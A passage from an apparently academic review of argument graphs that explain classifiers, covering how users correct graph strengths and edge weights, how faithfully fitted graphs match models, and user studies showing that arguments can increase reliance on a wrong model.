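| Correction | "Zebra" | "Horse" | "Tiger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Remove "has stripes" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attack it with "the stripes are shadows", at 0.8 | 0.775 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Replace it with "has no stripes", at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

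In the last row, the new argument attacks "zebra" and "tiger" and supports "horse". Removing the argument that the animal has stripes leaves a tie between "zebra" and "horse", since a herbivore could be either, while asserting that it has no stripes gives "horse". So a user who isn't sure about the stripes should not have to claim that they are absent.

Most formal systems make this hard to express, since everyone must accept an argument that nothing attacks, like the one about the leap year in the fishing example. Müller (2024), in *Arguing with Doubt*, objects that people in real discussions may doubt a claim without having a counterargument. For example, someone might argue that it will rain next week because Alexa, a certified meteorologist, said so. A listener may doubt that Alexa said this without claiming that she didn't, and the speaker then has to provide evidence.

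In Müller's frameworks, each argument has premises and a conclusion, and a reasonable position can leave out an argument that nobody has attacked. This gives supporting arguments a purpose, because there is little point in backing up a premise that everyone must accept anyway. Müller also distinguishes statements that a person may simply doubt from those they must accept unless someone attacks them. A hospital might put a doctor's impression in the first group and a laboratory result in the second. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) takes up the same idea.

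Müller's semantics return sets of acceptable arguments and statements instead of strengths. In a QBAF that uses DF-QuAD, a user can imitate doubt by lowering an argument's base score. An argument with a base score of 0 and no supporters has the same effect as a missing one, so doubting the stripes completely gives the same tie as removing them.

### Finding the numbers for a wanted strength

A user may accept all the arguments but disagree about how much one matters to another. Edge weights express this. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, ask which edge weights between 0 and 1 would give a claim a particular final strength. Their method has four steps:

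1. Find the highest and lowest strengths that any weights could produce. Every strength in between is also possible.
2. Change each weight by a tiny amount and measure the effect on the claim.
3. Adjust every weight in proportion to its effect.
4. Repeat until the strength is within 0.01 of the target, and start again from other weights if the search gets stuck.

In the zebra graph, every edge starts with a weight of 1. The strength of "zebra" can range from 0.5, if neither feature contributes, to 0.875. For a target of 0.7, the method lowers the weights of both supports to about 0.45. It cannot reach a target of 0.4 because nothing attacks "zebra".

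The paper's own example shows why the first step is important. A film is rated 0.827 and a user wants the rating to be 0.3. The example uses the formula for neural networks, in which supports and attacks change a claim's log-odds. The film's log-odds are 1.56. Its two supporters have strengths of only 0.168 and 0.125 and its attacker has 0.020, so changing their weights can lower the log-odds by at most 0.31. The rating therefore can't fall below about 0.78. To get 0.3, the user would have to dispute the film's base score or add stronger arguments against the film.

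The method reached the target strength in every test, on random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments and on graphs shaped like neural networks with up to 904 edges. The average time never exceeded 13 seconds. But the target was always the midpoint between the highest and lowest possible strengths, so a solution was certain to exist. The tests measured whether the search works, and involved no users or real decisions.

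### How far a correction reaches

A correction can change a single decision, the graph used for later cases, or the classifier itself. Suppose a bank uses a graph to explain a neural network's decisions, and a loan officer finds that one argument counts a debt the applicant has repaid. Removing the argument may lead the bank to approve this loan. If the officer removes it from a graph that the bank uses for everyone, later explanations change too. In both cases the network computes the same class probabilities as before, so the edited graph describes it less faithfully.

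To change the network, the bank has to retrain it or alter its weights. If the graph is an exact translation of the network, the bank can copy an edited weight from the graph back into the network, but this affects every applicant whose result depends on that weight. If the classifier is itself an argument graph, as the case-based ones are, changing the shared graph changes the classifier directly.

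In *Argument Based Machine Learning*, Možina, Žabkar and Bratko (2007) use human arguments to train a program that learns rules from examples. The program looks for an example that its rules often get wrong, and an expert explains why that example has its label. The expert can also say that the label holds despite certain features. The program must then find a rule that covers the example and agrees with the expert's reasons.

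Suppose every applicant in a small dataset who repaid a loan had both a steady income and blond hair. A rule about hair would fit the data as well as a rule about income. If an expert says that just one of these applicants repaid because of the income, the program can no longer explain that example by hair colour alone. Uncertainty about which rule is right is epistemic, and the expert's explanation reduces it without any new cases. If the expert is wrong, the classifier becomes more certain without good reason.

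Shao and colleagues proposed a plan in 2020 in which experts argue with a classifier, and the plan also includes revising the model. According to Yin and colleagues, people can contest the arguments behind a decision even when a correct output rests on faulty reasoning. Ordinary labels help little here, because a correct label gives the training program no error to fix.

### Tuning the graph until it agrees

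Making a graph easier to correct also makes it easier for users to get any result they like. In the zebra graph, changing the features' base scores could never put "horse" ahead, but changing the edge weights can. If a user removes the effect of stripes on "zebra" and "horse" and gives the support of "herbivore" for "zebra" a weight of 0.5, "zebra" falls to 0.625 and "horse" rises to 0.75. Recomputing these scores would reveal no mistake, even though the user has declared stripes irrelevant to whether an animal is a zebra.

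When every base score could change, Kampik and colleagues' program achieved almost any order of the final arguments, which makes the search methods' success rates look less reassuring. One safeguard, which their method allows, is to decide in advance which arguments a user may change. Preferring the smallest change also helps, although a small change can still be wrong.

Testing a correction on other cases is a stronger safeguard. A graph in which stripes are irrelevant would do badly on other zebras. Yin and colleagues suggest searching, in future work, for weights that give the desired results in several cases at once, or in as many of them as possible.

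*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* proposes a system that records corrections. Language models generate arguments about how to label industrial data, and an employee called a steward can accept, reject, modify or add arguments before the system stores the label. The record contains every argument, the scores before and after the review, the steward's name and the reason for each change.

In one invented example, the candidate causes of a fault in an air-conditioning unit are a faulty sensor and a loose damper linkage. Each cause's score is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of those against it. At first, the sensor scores 0.907 and the linkage 0.839. The steward then rejects an argument based on a service bulletin about faulty sensors, because the bulletin covers other serial numbers, and adds the argument that replacing the sensor did not fix the fault.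 The sensor's score falls to −1.016, which leaves the linkage with the higher score.

Rejecting the bulletin would have been enough even without the steward's new argument, since recomputing the graph with neither gives the sensor a score of about −0.04. If she had kept the bulletin and lowered its base score to 0, the sensor would still have scored about 0.65. The system's formula gives even an isolated argument with a base score of 0 a strength of 0.5, so setting an argument's base score to 0 does much less than rejecting it, unlike under DF-QuAD. The system automatically gives any argument that a steward adds a base score of 0.85, whatever its quality.

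Another example shows why the researchers warn that the strengths are not calibrated probabilities. Two labels for a temperature sensor have scores of 0.045 and 0.044. The program rescales these to 1.00 and 0.99 for display, which a reviewer could easily mistake for high confidence in both labels. The paper recommends displaying the original scores as well.

The design would also control how corrections spread. Only verified decisions would become precedents for later cases, and a reviewer could withdraw a precedent, which would flag every decision that relied on it. The researchers have not built this, and they tested the scoring only on invented data. Their program also still overwrites an argument when someone edits it twice. A complete record would let an auditor find a steward who keeps rejecting inconvenient arguments, but someone would still have to check whether the rejections were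 right.

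## How closely the graph matches the model, and whether people benefit

Questioning or correcting an argument graph reveals something about a classifier only if the two behave alike. The exact translation of a neural network guarantees this, and so does the graph of a random forest with two classes. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the labels has no such guarantee, so they have to fit a graph to those labels and measure how often it agrees with the classifier.

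A graph that closely matches the model may still not help anyone. People can like an explanation and make worse decisions because of it, so researchers have to test separately whether they benefit.

### Graphs fitted from outside

van Lente (2022), in *Everyday Argumentative Explanations for AI*, builds arguments from single features. The method, called EVAX, works as follows:

1. Run the training cases through the classifier and record its labels.
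2. For each feature value and each class, calculate the share of cases with that value that get that label. This share is the strength of the argument from the value to the class.
3. For a new case, collect the arguments that start from its own feature values, and keep the 20 strongest.
4. Let each argument attack every argument for a different class that is not stronger than itself.
5. Return the class that the grounded extension supports. If the extension is empty, return the most common class.

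Suppose a bank's classifier refuses 90% of unemployed applicants, but grants loans to 89% of people with savings, 89% of homeowners and 89% of people with a long credit history. An unemployed homeowner with savings and a long credit history applies. The argument from unemployment is the strongest, so nothing attacks it, and it defeats the other three. The graph returns "refuse", and would do so even if a dozen arguments at 89% favoured granting the loan.

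The strongest argument determines the label unless it ties with an argument for another class, so the rest of the graph has no effect. Van Lente's results confirm this. In all 16 tests, keeping one argument per case gave the same fidelity as keeping more. The average fidelity was 95%.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
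| Adult (income) | 95% | 93% | 88% | 91% |
| Mushroom | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Iris | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Wine | 94% | 94% | 92% | 86% |

The graph matched the neural network least closely on the wine dataset, where they gave different labels to 14% of the wines. The network was right 83% of the time and the graph 97%, so the graph must have been right almost every time they differed. The graph is the better classifier here, but it is a poor guide to the network because it doesn't show about 14 of the network's 17 errors per 100 wines.

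The strengths don't measure the classifier's uncertainty either. An argument has a strength of 0.9 if the classifier rejects 90% of unemployed applicants, regardless of its confidence in each rejection.

In *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI method*, from the same year, Vilone and Longo built arguments from whole regions of the input space. They trained a neural network on each of five datasets, grouped the cases by the label the network gave them, and divided each group into clusters. They then turned each cluster into a rule with a minimum and maximum for every relevant feature and the network's label as its conclusion.

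Two rules conflict if they have different conclusions and some cases satisfy both. The weight of an attack is the share of these cases to which the network gives the attacker's label. If the network labels 20 of the shared cases Q and 30 of them S, the rule for S attacks with a weight of 0.6 and the rule for Q with 0.4. Only attacks with a weight of at least 0.55 count. For a new case, a semantics ranks the rules that apply, and the top rule determines the label. If rules for different classes tie for the top rank, the case gets the class with the most top-ranked rules, or "undecided" if those counts are equal.

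Vilone and Longo compared these graphs with decision trees that describe the same networks.

| Dataset | Fidelity, graph | Fidelity, tree | Rules, graph | Rules, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 294 | 4,064 |
| Avila (copyists of a manuscript) | 0.52 | 0.59 | 139 | 1,614 |
| Credit card default | 0.80 | 0.99 | 491 | 686 |
| Hotel bookings | 0.52 | 0.97 | 151 | 6,041 |
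| Online shopping | 1.00 | 1.00 | 108 | 52 |

The graphs had fewer rules than the trees on four of the five datasets and were less faithful to the network on four. The Avila figures need some caution, because the paper reports that the tree agrees with the network on 59% of cases but is only 12% accurate. Since the network was right more than 90% of the time, the tree should be right on about half of the cases.

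Vilone and Longo conclude that the graphs are simpler and therefore easier to understand, but that is doubtful for a single case. Exactly one rule in a tree applies to each person, whereas any two rules in the Adult graph both apply to 90% of the people on average, so a typical person satisfies most of the 294 rules. Rules are then likely to conflict in nearly every case, so conflict can't be used to identify the doubtful ones. The hotel rules are also twice as long as the tree's, with an average of 32 conditions against 16.

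The threshold of 0.55 can also hide doubt. If two rules share 41 cases, 20 with one label and 21 with the other, the attacks have weights of 0.49 and 0.51. Neither is high enough to count, so the graph shows no conflict where the network's labels are most evenly divided. Such a case may still end up "undecided", but the paper doesn't report how many cases did, or whether the network was unsure about them.

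The graphs are also unstable. A robustness test checks whether a result stays the same under small changes to the input that don't change the network's label. On this test, the Adult graph scored 0.04 and the tree 0.99. Most of the flips in this graph's labels would come from the graph itself, though an outsider might take easily flipped labels as a sign that a case lies near the network's boundary.

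### What a fidelity of 95% can hide

Suppose a classifier gives 90 out of 100 applicants a probability close to 0 or 1, and the other ten a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. A graph that copies the 90 clear labels and tosses a coin for the rest will match 95 of the classifier's labels on average. Its fidelity is as high as EVAX's, but it contains no information about the ten uncertain cases.

Stronger tests look at the numbers behind the labels.

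| Test | How to run it | Argument graphs that have faced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on class probabilities | Average the gap between the graph's number and the classifier's probability | Exact translations of neural networks pass by construction, and *SpArX* measures the gap between outputs |
| Agreement on which cases are uncertain | Rank cases by a sign of doubt in the graph, and check whether the classifier is unsure or wrong about the top ones | Only small or indirect tests, such as ArgEML's five dilemmas |
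| Calibration | Group cases by final strength, and compare each group with the outcomes | Argumentative language models and Riveret's argumentation machine, but only through scores that mix calibration with accuracy |

A graph can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a graph that exactly copies an overconfident classifier matches its class probabilities but is badly calibrated. Correcting the graph's numbers would improve its calibration but make it a worse description of the classifier. Developers have to decide whether a final strength should describe the classifier or the chance that the label is right.

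The baseline for ranking doubtful cases is the classifier's own class probability, which usually takes no extra computation to obtain. Houston and Cosma (2023), in *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty*, compared this baseline with a method that does not use arguments. They describe each case by seven measures of difficulty, including how mixed the classes of its nearest neighbours in the training data are and the size of the group it falls into in a fully grown decision tree. A second system combines the measures into an estimate of the risk that the classifier is wrong. It identified the cases at risk better than the predicted probabilities did. Neither van Lente nor Vilone and Longo ran such a comparison, so it is unknown whether the attacks in their graphs add any information to the class probability.

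There is some reason to expect that attacks and supports could help. Houston and Cosma describe earlier work by Sharma and Bilgic, who divided uncertain cases into those with strong evidence for more than one class and those with little evidence for any. They used the two groups to choose which cases to label next for training. Choosing cases with conflicting evidence worked better than the usual method of choosing the cases the model was least sure about, but choosing cases with too little evidence did not. A graph's supports and attacks can separate these two groups, as they did for the loan applicants.

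### What people think of the explanations

In their 2024 survey, Rago and colleagues called the lack of user studies "another crucial gap" in work that combines argumentation and machine learning. User studies are just as scarce for explanations of Bayesian networks. Babakov (2025) found only two published ones, with 16 and 25 participants.

Most existing studies measure people's opinions. Rago's *A Little of That Human Touch* summarises experiments in which film recommendations were explained through a text, a table or a conversation. People said they understood and trusted the recommender more after any of the three, and they differed widely in which they preferred. In *Argumentation based explanations*, another study of recommendations, arguments improved the perceived quality of the explanations and overall satisfaction, but apparently only among people who tend to decide intuitively.

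People may trust a recommender more without having good reason to. A bad film recommendation wastes only an evening, so these results are weak evidence about diagnoses or loans.

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight physicians from two hospitals to rate explanations for ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting and a psychogenic seizure. For each patient, the physicians saw three short arguments:

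- The patient probably has this diagnosis because of two features.
- With other features, the patient would probably have a different diagnosis.
- Two features make each of the other diagnoses unlikely.

The physicians found the first kind the most comprehensible and plausible, but they mostly said they wouldn't use any of the three to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, one reason they gave was that they weren't told how uncertain the prediction was or how reliable the explanation was. They also objected that every case came with the same types of argument, however ambiguous the case was. Evidently they still needed to know how sure the system was, even when it gave arguments for a diagnosis.

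The plausibility ratings also have little to do with fidelity. If one of the two most influential features was not on the doctors' list of features relevant to the diagnosis, Liedeker and colleagues replaced it with a less influential feature from the list. This made the arguments more plausible to a doctor, but it would also hide any reliance on medically irrelevant features, which a doctor would need to know about.

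The study could not show whether the arguments improved diagnoses, because the physicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the arguments. There was also little room for improvement, since all eight physicians got the diagnosis right in eight of the ten cases.

Newer work still relies heavily on ratings. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), participants compared three explanations of why a model was unsure about a claim, and were asked to judge the explanations rather than the claim. Their judgments can show which explanation people find clearest, but not which one helps them notice a wrong verdict.

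*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) shows how a study can measure performance separately from opinions. Its experiment on decision aids recorded Brier scores and completion times. Participants then reported how much they trusted the aid and whether they would like to use it often.

### What people do with them

The clearest warning about arguments comes from *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, a 2025 study of 80 participants by Feustel, Schindler and colleagues. Each participant entered data about a loan application and about diabetes risk, received a prediction for each, and discussed it with a chatbot. Half of the participants got their predictions from a model that the researchers had made systematically wrong by training it on reversed labels. In one of the two conversations, the chatbot could also offer arguments from a tree of supports and attacks, such as why savings matter for a loan.

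The researchers expected the arguments to reveal which model was wrong. The table gives the average agreement with the predictions of the wrong model and the correct model, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Scenario and model | Without arguments | With arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Loan, wrong model | 3.30 | 4.15 |
| Loan, correct model | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| Diabetes, wrong model | 3.13 | 3.12 |
| Diabetes, correct model | 3.62 | 4.19 |

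After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference is in the first row, where the arguments made people agree more with a model that was wrong. People seem to have taken arguments that a feature was relevant as arguments that the prediction was right. But "Savings are relevant to a loan" is true whether savings count for the applicant or, because of the reversed labels, against the applicant.

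Making the arguments available also reduced the share of conversations in which people looked at counterfactuals, from 71% to 36%. Counterfactuals were a more useful check, because one such as "with less savings, you would get the loan" could have revealed that the model's decisions were backwards.

The effect is less certain than its statistical significance suggests. Only 13 conversations about the wrong loan model included arguments. The "without arguments" column also includes conversations in which arguments were available but nobody asked for them, so part of the difference may come from differences between people who ask for arguments and people who don't.

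Explanations without a graph can have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made predictions about census and student data with a model's help. Those who got a neutral explanation followed the model more often than those who saw only its prediction, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. If each question has two possible answers and accuracy did not change, the extra times people followed the model must have been split evenly between wrong and right predictions. But the effect on reliance was small, so the study may have missed a small change in accuracy.

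### Stating the doubt, or declining to answer

Houston and Cosma cite an experiment in which participants trusted a model more, and followed it more readily, when it displayed a higher probability. An uncalibrated final strength can therefore do harm if a program displays it like a probability.

A classifier can also abstain, as several of the argument-based systems do when a case is undecided. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond to this. Participants read 30 phrases from shoppers and decided whether each described a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear, and a simulated assistant always labelled them correctly. The other ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". The assistant gave one group the correct labels for these, another group wrong labels, and a third group no labels.

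| Assistant's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on them | Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 76% | 5.78 |
| No label | 69% | 5.72 |
| Wrong label | 42% | 5.88 |

Wrong advice hurt far more than correct advice helped, and the 7-point gain from correct labels was not statistically significant. The 108 participants whose answers counted rated the three assistants about equally competent and trustworthy, including the one that misled them. More than half of the people who got wrong labels said the suggestions had not influenced them. People's own reports are therefore a poor measure of how good an assistant is or whether it affected them.

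These figures give a rough idea of when a classifier should abstain. If its label is right with probability p, participants' expected accuracy is 76p + 42(1 − p) per cent, which exceeds 69% only if p is above 0.79. A two-class classifier that is right 70% of the time on ambiguous cases would then do better to abstain on them. The calculation assumes that people respond to a mixture of right and wrong advice as they did to advice that was always right or always wrong, which Papenmeier and colleagues did not test. It also requires a calibrated p. The assistant in the experiment always identified ambiguous phrases correctly, whereas a real system would sometimes abstain on clear cases and give confident labels on ambiguous ones.

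The assistant gave no reason for abstaining on a particular phrase. An argument graph could supply one, and *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether that helps. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group saw only this, a second also got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of the uncertainty, which showed where the claim and two source documents agreed or conflicted. Everyone could open the documents and had to choose between using the model's verdict and doing more research.

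In all three groups, participants most often named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the model was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents.

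This suggests that each argument in a graph should link to its evidence, so that a sceptical user can check it. The evidence should also be easy to reach. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which the sources were links to outside pages, and people clicked on at least one of them only 22% to 28% of the time. If users have to open a graph separately, they may skip it just as often and see only the label.
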